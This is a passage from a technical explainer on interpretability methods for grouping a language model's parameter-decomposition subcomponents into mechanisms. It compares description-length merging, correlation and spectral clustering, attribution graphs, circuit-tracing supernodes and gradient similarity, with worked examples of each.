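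where $s_\Sigma$ is the total number of activations over all groups and $r_{i,j}$ is the rank of the merged group. The first line is the saving for every other group, whose entries get slightly shorter because the list has one entry fewer. The second line is the change in the cost of naming the two groups, and the third is the change in the cost of rank.

Implementing this from the appendix requires care with the symbol $s_{i,j}$. A page before the merge formula, Bushnaq and colleagues define it as the number of positions where both groups are active (the overlap). In the formula itself, it has to be the number of positions where at least one group is active (the union), because the merged group is active whenever either group is.

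We can check this on C and D after A and B have merged. There are then three groups and six activations, and the table gives a change of 18 − 19.5 = −1.5. With the union, which is 2, the formula gives

$$4\log_2\tfrac23+2\log_2 2-2\log_2 3+(4-1-1)\approx-1.5$$

as it should. With the overlap, which is 0, it gives −7.5. The mistake would be serious on real data, because groups that are never active together would seem to vanish from the bill when merged. Every possible merge would appear to lower the cost, and the algorithm would have no reason to stop before everything was in one group.

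This looks like a slip in notation, since Bushnaq and colleagues' rule for choosing $\alpha$ follows only if the count is the union. They have released a library for VPD called param-decomp. Goodfire's earlier code repository, *SPD*, lists clustering as still under development. A quick test for any implementation is to supply two frequent pieces that are never active together and set $\alpha$ very high. The computed change should be positive, and a negative result means the code is using the overlap instead of the union.

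The formula becomes easier to read after some rearranging. Let $o$ be the number of positions at which both groups are active, $n_i$ the number at which only $i$ is, and $n_j$ the number at which only $j$ is. Then, if the merged group's rank is the sum of the two ranks,

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,(r_i n_j+r_j n_i)-o\log_2 k-(s_\Sigma-o)\log_2\tfrac{k}{k-1}$$

One entry now replaces two wherever both groups are active, which saves $\log_2 k$ bits. But when only one group is active, the description must also include the other group's matrices, which the network didn't need. The last term is the saving from a shorter list.

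Bushnaq and colleagues treat the merged rank as the sum of the pieces' ranks, which they call an approximation. It is exact for pieces from different matrices. Within a single matrix the true rank can be lower, as with the eight circuits in Gibson's ping-pong network that add up to a rank-one matrix. The approximation helps when VPD's frequency penalty has split such a matrix into eight circuits, each used on different inputs. With the true rank, merging them would add nothing to the rank term and would shorten the list, so the clustering would undo the split at any value of $\alpha$. Counting the merged group as rank 8 penalizes the merge, which can keep the circuits separate.

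After each merge, the algorithm needs new counts. The overlap between the merged group and a third group can't be calculated from the pairwise overlaps alone, because all three original groups may be active at the same position. To get exact counts, an implementation has to keep each group's record of 0s and 1s over the data, combine the records of the two merged groups, and count again.

### Choosing a merge and stopping

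Always choosing the merge that gives the shortest description could lead the algorithm into a poor grouping that no single further merge improves. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore choose merges at random, strongly favoring those that give shorter descriptions. They rank all pairs by the description length after merging, from shortest ($J=0$) to longest, and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{-\gamma J}$, where the decay rate $\gamma$ is 0.2.

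With 10,000 groups there are about 50 million pairs, but the top-ranked pair has an 18% chance of being chosen, the top five have 63% between them, and the top ten have 86%. So the algorithm skips the best merge more than four times out of five. Early in a run this hardly matters, because there are many good merges and the skipped one will probably come up again soon. It matters more near the end, when only a few merges still shorten the description. A pair's probability depends on its rank and not on how much better or worse it is than the others, so the fourth-ranked merge has the same chance whether it is excellent or terrible.

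The algorithm also never splits a group, so a run cannot undo a bad merge. Randomness can help it avoid a bad sequence of merges. A sensible precaution is to run it several times and compare the total description lengths.

Merging continues until every subcomponent is in one group. Bushnaq and colleagues then find the step at which $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ crossed zero and take the groups at that step as the components. In the example with four pieces, always choosing the merge with the lowest $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ gives changes of −10.5, −1.5 and +6, so the components are A with B and C with D. With random choices, the change may cross zero several times, because the algorithm can draw a merge that increases the description length while merges that reduce it remain. Recording the total description length at every step would show how much depends on which crossing one uses.

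### What alpha decides

At $\alpha=0$, machinery adds nothing to the description length, so the shortest description is one group containing the entire network. At a very high $\alpha$, the algorithm merges only pieces that are always active together and pieces that are never active. Between these extremes, $\alpha$ determines how much two pieces must co-activate to count as one mechanism.

Take two rank-one pieces that are each active at $s$ positions. Let co be the fraction of one piece's active positions at which the other is active too. They are both active at $\text{co}\cdot s$ positions, and each is active alone at $(1-\text{co})s$. If we ignore the saving from a shorter list, merging them saves $\text{co}\cdot s\log_2 k$ and costs $2\alpha(1-\text{co})s$. Merging therefore pays when

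$$\alpha<\frac{\text{co}}{1-\text{co}}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

which is the condition that Bushnaq and colleagues offer as a guide to choosing $\alpha$. With $k=10{,}000$, the second factor is about 6.6. Two pieces that share 90% of their active positions merge if $\alpha$ is below about 60. At 50% the limit is 6.6, and at 10% it is 0.74.

Pieces often differ in frequency. Suppose one is active 1,000 times and another 100 times, and the second is never active without the first. The rarer one could be a special case of the more common one, or a separate mechanism that depends on it. Merging them saves $100\log_2 k$, or about 1,329 bits, but adds $900\alpha$, because the description would include the rarer piece at 900 positions where it is inactive. So the two merge only if $\alpha$ is below about 1.5, even though the rarer piece is as dependent on the other as it could be.

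Rearranging these conditions gives what two rank-one pieces must satisfy for a given $\alpha$ when there are 10,000 groups. Both columns again ignore the saving from a shorter list.

| $\alpha$ | Overlap needed if equally frequent | Relative frequency needed if one occurs only with the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 13% | 7% |
| 10 | 60% | 43% |
| 100 | 94% | 88% |

Two pieces in the same cluster at $\alpha=1$ may therefore be active together only an eighth of the time, while two in the same cluster at $\alpha=100$ are hardly ever active without each other.

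The requirement gets stricter as groups grow, because each time the new piece is active alone, the description must include the whole group. A piece that is active as often as a group of nine, with an overlap of 50%, joins only if $\alpha$ is below about 1.3, compared with 6.6 for two single pieces. This keeps large groups from absorbing everything nearby, but the group for a mechanism with many parts may lack its last few members.

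Counting bits doesn't give a useful value for $\alpha$. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 3,072 matrix contains 3,840 numbers, or 61,440 bits at 16 bits each. With $\alpha$ at that value, two equally frequent pieces would need an overlap of about 99.99% to merge, so almost nothing would merge. The cost is also the same for a rank-one piece of an attention matrix, which contains only 1,536 numbers, because it depends on rank and not size. So the cost isn't a literal message length, and $\alpha$ expresses how much we care about keeping the description of a single input short. Bushnaq and colleagues present it in much the same way.

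### Rare pieces that never occur together

Bushnaq and colleagues get their condition on $\alpha$ by assuming that $\log_2(k-1)$ and $\log_2 k$ are practically equal when $k$ is large. The difference is indeed tiny, about $1.44/k$ bits, but each merge saves that amount on every activation in the dataset. The total saving is about

$$\frac{1.44\,s_\Sigma}{k}=1.44\,\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average number of activations per group. A larger $k$ doesn't make this negligible, since what matters is how the average group's activation count compares with the counts of the two groups that might merge. For two rare groups, the saving can be larger than anything else in the calculation.

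Consider two rank-one pieces that are never active at the same position, each of which is active $s$ times. Merging them costs $2\alpha s$ in rank and saves nothing through overlap. It still lowers the total cost if

$$s<\frac{0.72}{\alpha}\,\bar{s}$$

At $\alpha=1$, two unrelated pieces merge if each is active less than about 72% as often as the average group. In the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, the average live subcomponent is active at about 2.1% of token positions. So at the start of a run with $\alpha=1$, any two pieces that are each active at less than about 1.5% of positions would be eligible to merge, even if they were never active in the same text.

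The exact formula confirms this. Suppose there are 10,000 groups with 300 activations each on average, and $\alpha$ is 2. The limit should be about 108 activations. Merging two unrelated pieces with 100 activations each changes the description length by 400 − 433 = −33, so they merge. With 110 activations each, the change is 440 − 433 = +7, so they stay separate. Now suppose one piece is active 100 times, always together with another piece that is active 1,000 times. Merging those two changes the description length by 1,800 − 1,329 − 433 = +38. At this setting, the algorithm favors merging a rare piece with another rare piece that it never occurs with over merging it with one that is always active when it is.

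If exactly one of $N$ equally frequent rank-one pieces is active at each position, co-activation gives no reason to group any of them. But if they are put into groups of $m$, the description length per activation is $\log_2(N/m)+\alpha m$, which is lowest when $m$ is about $1.44/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the shortest description would put about 14 unrelated pieces in every cluster.

The saving also tends to grow during the run as the list gets shorter. Merging two groups that are never active together leaves $s_\Sigma$ unchanged and lowers $k$, so $\bar{s}$ rises. A merge that would slightly lengthen the description early on can therefore shorten it later, which is another way for $\Delta\mathcal{L}$ to cross zero more than once.

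These results come from arithmetic on the published description-length formula, not from observing clusters in a real model. How often such merges would happen depends on $\alpha$ and on how unevenly activations are spread over the pieces. An easy way to look for them is to count how often the members of each finished cluster are active together and flag any member that is never active with the others.

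It should also be possible to prevent most of them. One way is to forbid merges between groups that overlap no more than chance would predict. Another is to give frequent groups shorter codes, as Morse code does with common letters, so that naming group $i$ takes $\log_2(s_\Sigma/s_i)$ bits. Merging two unrelated, equally frequent pieces then saves exactly one bit each time either is active and nothing otherwise. They merge only if $\alpha$ is below 1, so rarity no longer matters, but low values of $\alpha$ can still merge unrelated pieces.

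### The clusters in the VPD paper

The appendix describing Bushnaq and colleagues' method gives the cutoff of 0.01 and the decay rate of 0.2, but not the value of $\alpha$ or the number of clusters. Because they didn't tune $\alpha$ carefully, they warn that the components they report may not be the best possible grouping. Without $\alpha$, a reader can't tell whether two pieces in the same cluster are nearly always active together or only occasionally.

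Mayner applied other clustering methods to a VPD decomposition of the same model and tried several cluster counts. Of these, 1,024 did the least damage to the model's predictions on validation text. Because Mayner compared the counts by their effect on predictions, this result doesn't show how many clusters minimizing description length would have produced.

One of the few places where clusters appear is a case study of how the model closes an angle bracket. Given an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. In the web edition of the paper, Goodfire describes a "left angled brackets" component that includes one piece of the second layer's value matrix and two pieces of the third layer's. All of its members seem to matter mainly on left angle brackets. Another component has four members, at least two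 in the third layer's value matrix, and also responds to left curly braces, opening quotation marks and the start of links.

The first of these clusters spans two layers, and its pieces plausibly have related jobs. But the description of when they matter can't confirm the grouping, because the algorithm grouped them by when they matter. The value pieces in the two layers might carry the same information about the bracket along separate routes, or the network might later use what each carries for a different purpose. The description length would be the same in either case, because it depends only on rank and on when the pieces are active.

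## Grouping by correlation, attribution or gradient

Other methods group components by how strongly their importances correlate, whether one feeds into another, or how the loss responds to weight changes, rather than by description length. These methods can produce different clusters from the same decomposition because each implies a different criterion for treating two components as one mechanism.

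### Correlated importances

*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a way to group SPD's subcomponents across layers. It first computes the Pearson correlation between the importance scores of every two subcomponents $i$ and $j$ over a set of inputs $x$:

$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{\sum_x (g_i(x)-\bar g_i)(g_j(x)-\bar g_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (g_i(x)-\bar g_i)^2\,\sum_x (g_j(x)-\bar g_j)^2}}$$

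where $\bar g_i$ is the average importance of piece $i$. The result is 1 when the two scores rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 when neither helps to predict the other.

Subtracting the averages removes overlap due to chance. Two unrelated pieces that each matter on half of all inputs will both matter on about a quarter of them, but their correlation is about 0. Rare pieces that never matter on the same input, which the description-length algorithm may merge, have a correlation just below zero (−0.01 if each matters on 1% of inputs).

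The same subtraction also hides dependence on pieces that matter on almost every input. Suppose a value piece matters on 1% of inputs and depends on a key piece that matters on 99%, including all of that 1%. Their correlation is only 0.01. If the key piece mattered equally on every input, its score would never vary and the correlation would be undefined. VPD's decomposition contains pieces like this, including a key piece in the fourth layer that matters on almost every token.

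### Spectral clustering with four pieces

The correlations become a graph in which each subcomponent is a point and each link has a weight. Spectral clustering then looks for groups of points with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest. Take two pieces from the first layer of a network and two from the second, with importances of 0 or 1 on twelve inputs:

| Piece | Layer | Inputs on which it matters |
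|---|---|---|
| E | first | 1 to 4 |
| F | second | 2 to 5 |
| G | first | 4 to 7 |
| H | second | 5 to 8 |

The correlation is 0.625 between E and F and between G and H, and 0.25 between F and G. The other three pairs are negatively correlated. Setting their correlations to zero leaves a chain, E–F–G–H, with a weak link in the middle.

The next step is to build a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of one piece's links, and each other entry is the weight of one link with a minus sign:

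$$L=\begin{pmatrix}0.625&-0.625&0&0\\-0.625&0.875&-0.25&0\\0&-0.25&0.875&-0.625\\0&0&-0.625&0.625\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is useful because of what happens if we give each piece $i$ a number $v_i$. With $M_{ij}$ for the weight of a link,

$$v^\top L\,v=\sum_{i<j}M_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2$$

so the total is small when strongly linked pieces get similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that keep this total lowest for their length. Here the eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 1.25 and 1.55. The eigenvector for 0 gives every piece the same number and is no help. The one for 0.20 is (0.59, 0.40, −0.40, −0.59), which puts E and F on one side of zero and G and H on the other.

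Finally, an algorithm called k-means sorts the pieces into $k$ groups according to their numbers in the first $k$ eigenvectors. With $k=2$, it groups E with F and G with H, so each cluster spans both layers. A jump like the one from 0.20 to 1.25 is a common reason for choosing two clusters.

A bad choice of $k$ can split strongly linked pairs and also join weakly linked pieces. The third eigenvector is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), and adding it makes F and G the closest pair. With $k=3$, the best k-means solution therefore joins F with G and puts E and H in separate clusters, which breaks both strong pairs and keeps the weak one. Clusters that appear at only one value of $k$ are therefore suspect, which is a reason to try several values. Spectral clustering also assigns every piece to a cluster, so pieces with no strong links may end up together.

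The analyst must also choose how to treat negative correlations. Using their absolute values would give E and H a link of 0.5, even though the two components never matter on the same input. The best split into two would not change, but the second and third eigenvalues would be 0.94 and 1.5, making the case for two clusters much weaker.

*Cross-Layer Clustering* reports that the method recovered the true structure of synthetic models with known circuits, including dependencies between layers. In small language models, it found clusters spanning several layers, and the inputs that activated them most suggested consistent functions, such as tracking the salient entities in a text or handling tense. These claims come from the abstract, which gives no scores or baseline and doesn't explain how the method treats negative correlations or chooses $k$. The language-model result is also weak evidence,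 because components grouped by co-activation tend to have similar top examples whether or not they form a mechanism. *Cross-Layer Clustering* calls the clusters "high-quality hypotheses for follow-up causal tests", which seems about right.

### Following influence from piece to piece

Two subcomponents can belong to the same computation without mattering at the same token position. In the text "The princess lost her crown", the 67-million-parameter model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To see how the model makes this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues built an attribution graph. Each point in the graph is a subcomponent at a particular token position, and each link measures how strongly one point influences another.

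The strongest path starts at "princess" with two pieces of the first layer's MLP. They feed a piece of the fourth layer's value matrix, still at "princess". That piece feeds an attention output piece at "lost", which raises the probability of "her". Without the output piece, the model's top prediction becomes "his". VPD's clustering algorithm compares importances only at the same position, so it has no direct evidence that the value piece and the output piece belong together. Correlating importances over whole texts might link them, but it would also link pieces that only respond to the same topic.

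Each link in the graph is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{*}\cdot a_{c'}\cdot g_{c'}$$

Here $a_c=V_c^\top\varphi$ is the amount of the direction $V_c$ in subcomponent $c$'s input $\varphi$, and $g_{c'}$ is the source's causal importance. The asterisk means that the calculation blocks every path through a third subcomponent. Suppose a source affects its target directly with a slope of 0.5. It also affects a middle subcomponent with a slope of 3, and that subcomponent affects the target with a slope of 1. The ordinary derivative is 3.5, but the attribution uses only the direct slope of 0.5. If the source has activation 2 and importance 1, the attribution is 1. A direct link may skip several layers, because each block in a transformer adds its output to a running total that all later blocks receive as input.

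A single prompt provides too little evidence for grouping components. Bushnaq and colleagues also sum attributions over the whole dataset, then divide by the source's total importance and by the typical size of the target's activation. This gives the source's average influence on the target per use. These averages could be fed into a clustering algorithm, though Bushnaq and colleagues used the graphs to study particular behaviours. Positive and negative influences may cancel in the sum, so they also compute a version that ignores the sign of the target's activation.

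Comparing graphs for two similar prompts may be more informative than either graph alone. The graph for "princess" has 150 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost his crown". Subcomponents that detect the verb and promote a pronoun appear in both graphs, but those that carry forward the information that the subject is female appear only in the "princess" graph. This is some reason to treat the two groups as separate mechanisms, even though both are active on the "princess" prompt.

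Influence alone does not divide a network into clusters. The query and key pieces that direct attention from "lost" to "princess" matter almost everywhere, because they are part of a general mechanism for attending to the previous token. Clustering by every strong link would join the femaleness mechanism to everything else that uses these two pieces. Influence also misses pieces that work in parallel. Two rank-one pieces that together pass two numbers through a matrix unchanged may form one mechanism, but no link connects them because neither feeds the other.

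### What the graphs leave out

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, but removing a subcomponent is a large change. The difference is most serious in attention, where a softmax function turns scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with scores of 10 and 0, and one subcomponent is responsible for the whole 10. The first position gets 99.995% of the attention. Multiplying the gradient by the score gives an estimate that removing the subcomponent would lower this share by about 0.05 percentage points, but it would actually fall to 50%. Bushnaq and colleagues warn about this effect, which occurs when attention is saturated. In clustering, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent could therefore jointly determine where a head attends and still have only weak gradient-based links to what follows.

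An attribution graph also doesn't contain enough information to compute the output. For example, when $x$ and $y$ both equal 1, the functions $x+y-1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ both output 1, and each input has an attribution of 1 in both. But if we set both inputs to 0, the first function outputs −1 and the second outputs 0. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore distinguish the attribution graph from the computation itself, which would include the functions that connect the pieces.

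The pruning method also affects which mechanisms the graph shows. Hundreds of subcomponents are active on most prompts, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for a smaller set that preserves one chosen prediction. When they kept subcomponents only in proportion to their importance, six were enough for the princess prompt and gave "her" a probability of 0.895. An adversary that could scale down the supposedly unneeded subcomponents reduced this to less than 0.0005. The graph with 150 subcomponents came from a search that included such an adversary, and its probability fell only to 0.443. The smaller graph leaves out the subcomponents that keep other predictions down, although it looks like two neat mechanisms. Clusters based on it would leave them out too.

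The graph for the angle-bracket prompt shows the second and third layers working partly in series. The second layer carries information about the opening bracket to the position where the model must close it, and this information helps to trigger a third-layer query that looks back for an opening delimiter. But the members of the "left angled brackets" cluster that Bushnaq and colleagues name are value pieces at the opening bracket, while the pieces that connect the layers are output and query pieces at the later position. The graph therefore doesn't show that the cluster contains the whole computation.

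Bushnaq and colleagues' rough measure of interference within a single MLP, which cast doubt on the second layer's MLP, is also relevant to the clusters. For each pair of pieces, it multiplies how far they write to the same neurons by how often both matter with large activations at the same position. Many of the high values were between pieces in the same cluster, which is encouraging. Others came from a few pieces that interact with nearly everything. But some of the agreement with the clusters is automatic, because the second factor is itself a kind of co-activation. A useful check would be whether members of a cluster still share more neurons than equally co-active pieces from different clusters.

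### Supernodes in circuit tracing

Researchers who study activations have the same grouping problem. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs of Anthropic language models with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its units, called features, reads the activations at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Even a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of these features, so the researchers grouped similar ones by hand into "supernodes".

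In one example, a model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts, and all three have positive links to the same later features. Only the word's first letter matters on this prompt, so the three form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues generally want a supernode's members to promote each other and to push later features in the same direction. They also sometimes group features by the contexts in which they are active, by their effect on the output or by their links. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering the features' output vectors or the graph's table of links, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

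Grouping features into a supernode is a weaker claim than identifying a parameter component. A supernode groups features by what they contribute on one prompt, and the same features might need separate groups on another. For example, one supernode in a study of a prompt about Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". This does no harm when explaining one prompt, but a parameter component is supposed to do the same job wherever the network uses it.

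The features also belong to a network trained to imitate the original model. The largest such network for Anthropic's 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. In the first version of the method, Ameisen and colleagues held attention patterns fixed, so their graphs show what information moves between positions but not why the model moves it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

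### Automating the supernodes

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced hand grouping with a similarity score. For each feature on each prompt, it records how much each input token contributes to the feature's activation and how much the feature contributes to each candidate output token. The score for two features on one prompt is the harmonic mean of two cosine similarities, one between their input contributions and one between their output contributions, with negative values set to zero. The score is high only if both similarities are high. A pair with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Two features that push the output in opposite directions score 0.

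Arora and colleagues average these scores over the prompts on which both features appear in the graph, then apply spectral clustering with a number of clusters that they set by hand. They tested this on MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city. With 64 clusters, the results included these:

| Method | Variation in cluster size | Silhouette score | Pairs with opposite effects |
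|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| k-means on the raw lists | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The first column is the standard deviation of cluster size divided by its mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The first two methods differ only in whether the Laplacian is rescaled by each feature's total link weight. Their silhouette scores are almost the same, but without the rescaling a few clusters become very large and mix features that work against each other. The abstract of *Cross-Layer Clustering* doesn't specify which Laplacian the paper uses, and this table suggests that the choice could greatly change its clusters. Even the best silhouette scores are low, which implies that many features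 lie between clusters.

Arora and colleagues' score could be adapted to subcomponents, and could then link pieces in different layers or at different positions. But it can't distinguish two copies of a step from two successive steps. If one piece takes input only from "princess" and passes its signal to a second piece, which affects only "her", both depend on the same input and affect the same output, so they score 1. That result is good for someone who wants the whole chain as one component, but for someone who wants each step separately it is a mistake that only other prompts can correct.

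Two other methods group features by concept. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes one that names each feature after the word on which it is most active, or the word it seems to promote, and groups features that share a name and a role. To test the groups, the paper suppresses the features for one entity and amplifies those for another. The control is a set of features with matching total influence on the output, chosen without regard to concept. This is sensible because suppressing any influential features is likely to change the output.

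*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) takes a simpler approach and has a language model group the features using their descriptions. On the capital-city task, this method found a group for the unstated middle step, such as Vermont between Burlington and Montpelier, on 97 of 100 prompts. It placed 60.2% of transcoder features in groups but only 21.6% of MLP neurons, which suggests that many neurons have no clear concept to group by. The method would be easy to try on VPD's labels, but any weaknesses in the labels would carry over to the groups.

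### Inputs that pull on the same weights

A different approach starts with the inputs. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu, Girit and Tegmark (2023) proposed that language models learn many separate skills, called quanta, roughly in order of how often each is useful. To look for these skills, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights for many individual token predictions, then grouped the predictions by applying spectral clustering to the angles between their gradients. One cluster contained predictions that continue a numerical sequence.

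The reasoning is easiest to see for a single matrix. Its gradient on one input is $\delta\varphi^\top$, where $\varphi$ is the activation going in and $\delta$ is the direction in which changing the matrix's output would increase the loss fastest. For two inputs, the cosine similarity of the gradients is

$$\cos(\delta,\delta')\cdot\cos(\varphi,\varphi')$$

so it is high when both factors are near 1 (or both near −1). Two inputs usually match if they bring similar activations to the matrix and would benefit from a similar change in what it writes.

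The result is a grouping of inputs, with each input in one group. The 67-million-parameter model needs 205 subcomponents at a typical position, and these probably belong to several mechanisms, so one group per input is too coarse. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) addressed this by writing each gradient as a combination of a few directions in weight space. The gradients come from the difference between the output on one input and a reference output. The method therefore finds parameter components directly, with no pieces to group afterwards.

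Gradients could still help to group existing subcomponents. If we scale one by a factor $m$, the loss at first changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial m}=(U^\top\delta)(V^\top\varphi)$$

which is the strength of the piece's signal multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to what it writes. Computing this on many inputs gives each piece a list of numbers, and pieces with similar lists affect the loss in similar ways. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest expressing gradients in terms of subcomponents to study what a training step teaches a model. Using the same numbers for clustering would be a small additional step, but they don't propose it.

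A serious problem with relying on gradients alone is that a piece can be essential and have a gradient of zero. In the network that computes $3x$, the output on the input 7 is 21. If that is the correct answer, the squared error is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, although removing the weight would produce an error of 441. Language models rarely predict a token with complete certainty, so their gradients don't vanish, but they become small on the tokens the models predict best. Comparing only the directions of gradients ignores their size, but noise affects the direction of a small gradient more. Chrisman and colleagues avoid the zero at the correct answer by comparing against a reference output.

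These measures can disagree about the same two pieces, as with the value piece and the output piece in the princess example.

| Measure | What it treats as one mechanism | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of importances | Pieces needed on the same occasions | Joins separate jobs that occur together, and misses pieces in constant use |
| Direct attribution | Pieces that feed one another | Misses pieces that work side by side, and underestimates saturated attention |
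| Similarity of attribution lists | Pieces with the same sources and the same effect on the output | Can't distinguish parallel copies from successive steps |
| Similarity of gradients | Pieces with the same effect on the loss | Says little about jobs that the network already does perfectly |

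## How grouping by co-activation goes wrong

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed grouping subcomponents that tend to matter on the same inputs. The description-length algorithm and correlation clustering both do this. A better formula would stop the description-length algorithm from merging rare, unrelated subcomponents, and a better decomposition would contain fewer subcomponents that already mix mechanisms. Other failures would remain, because parts of one mechanism can matter on different inputs and parts of different mechanisms can matter on the same inputs.

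### One mechanism, several tokens

An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a toy network trained to do this. Each 64-token sequence contains a special marker twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the network has to predict the token that followed the first marker. If # is the marker, the right answer after "k # r t b #" is r. The network has two attention layers with one head each, and no MLPs.

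The task takes two steps. In the first layer, the token after the first marker (the middle token) attends to that marker and stores the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker uses this information to attend to the middle token and receives that token's identity. The second step depends on the first because nothing at the middle token initially indicates what came before it.

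SPD's original importance predictors take input only from their own position, which is a problem when importance depends on the surrounding text. In Christensen and Smith's example, "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", such a predictor might have to assign the same importance to both occurrences of "bank", although the later one probably matters more for what follows. To address this, Christensen and Smith added a small attention network that passes information between positions before the prediction.

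The decomposition used 16 subcomponents. This is the average number that mattered at each kind of position:

| Matrix | First marker | Middle token | Final marker | Elsewhere | Pieces in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| First-layer key | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.183 | 1 |
| First-layer value | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-layer query | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
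| Second-layer key | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-layer value | 0 | 5.05 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

These are the two expected steps. In each layer, the query piece matters at the position that attends, and the key and value pieces matter at the position being attended to.

Christensen and Smith didn't cluster these pieces, but we can work out the likely groups from the table. Grouping by position would put the first-layer query with the second-layer key and values, because they all matter at the middle token. The first-layer key and value would form another group, and the second-layer query would be alone. The group at the middle token would therefore contain one part of the first step and most of the second.

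The correlations are just as misleading. Across all 64 positions, the first-layer query and the second-layer key have a correlation of about 0.97, although they belong to different steps. The first-layer query and key together direct attention to the first marker, but their correlation is about −0.04. Even the first-layer key and value, which share a position, have a correlation of only 0.26, because the key also matters at about 11 other positions in each sequence. Starting from 16 separate pieces, the description-length formula favors merging the first-layer query with the second-layer key even at $\alpha=60$, but favors merging the first-layer key and value only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.5.

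Ignoring positions and counting a piece as active if it matters anywhere in the sequence also fails. This task always needs both steps, so the five pieces outside the second-layer value matrix are active in every sequence. Their correlations are undefined because their activity never varies, and the description-length algorithm would put all five in one cluster at any value of $\alpha$. The activity of the 11 second-layer value pieces does vary, because which of them matter depends on the middle token's identity. Christensen and Smith think the network needs several of them to distinguish 128 possible tokens. A clustering algorithm would treat these pieces as only partly related, even though they work together to carry one token's identity.

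Sequences without a final marker wouldn't separate the steps either, because the first step affects the output only through the second and would stop mattering whenever the second did. One could reasonably conclude that this network has a single two-step mechanism and that grouping by sequence identifies it correctly. But in a language model, information about the previous token is probably useful to several later computations, so a cluster that tied it to just one of them would be wrong.

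Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering method is "blind" to circuits that span several positions, and they too use the query and key pieces of an induction head as an example. The second layer of their 67-million-parameter language model has a similar case. One query piece aligns with forms of "to be" and related verbs, but it usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. A key piece responds to "it", so in the phrase "it is", the key piece acts at "it" and the query piece acts at "is".

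Comparing each position with the one before it would catch "it is", but this query piece sometimes also attends to an "it" in an earlier, unrelated sentence. A better approach is to follow the attention. If $A_{t,t'}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $t'$, we can count how often a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$ matter at the two ends of the same link:

$$n_{c,c'}=\sum_{t,t'}A_{t,t'}\,g_c(t)\,g_{c'}(t')$$

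Christensen and Smith report that in the induction network, the middle token gives the first marker an attention share of 1.0. The count for the first-layer query and key is therefore about 1 per sequence, while the ordinary count at the same position is about 0.05. Counting value pieces and attention output pieces the same way would connect the value piece at "princess" with the output piece at "lost".

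The attention shares should come from the original network. In the induction decomposition, the decomposed network gives nearly the right output, but its first-layer attention is rather different from the original's, with a divergence of 0.385. The second layer's divergence is only 0.002.

In the language model, a single piece usually spans several attention heads, so it is more informative to measure what each pair contributes to the attention scores. Bushnaq and colleagues show that the score in head $h$ splits exactly into contributions from pairs of query and key pieces:

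$$\text{score}^h_{t,t'}=\sum_{c,c'}(V_c^\top\varphi_t)\,\big(U_c^{h\top}R_{t-t'}\,U_{c'}^h\big)\,(V_{c'}^\top\varphi_{t'})$$

Here $R_{t-t'}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions. They used this formula to study particular attention behaviours, but a clustering algorithm could also use it to identify which queries and keys work together.

Neither approach will find a partner for every value piece, because a value piece can matter without a matching key piece. Christensen and Smith point out that an attention layer keeps running when none of its query and key pieces is active. All the scores are then zero, so the softmax spreads attention evenly over the available positions. The language model's graph for closing an angle bracket has a fourth-layer value piece at the opening bracket but no fourth-layer key piece there.

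### Two jobs with the same trigger

Suppose the bracket piece and the indentation piece from the earlier example both matter at every position in computer code and nowhere else. In a sample of 10,000 positions, 500 of them code, the two pieces have a correlation of 1, and adding another million positions of the same kind would not change that. Merging them shortens the description at any value of $\alpha$.

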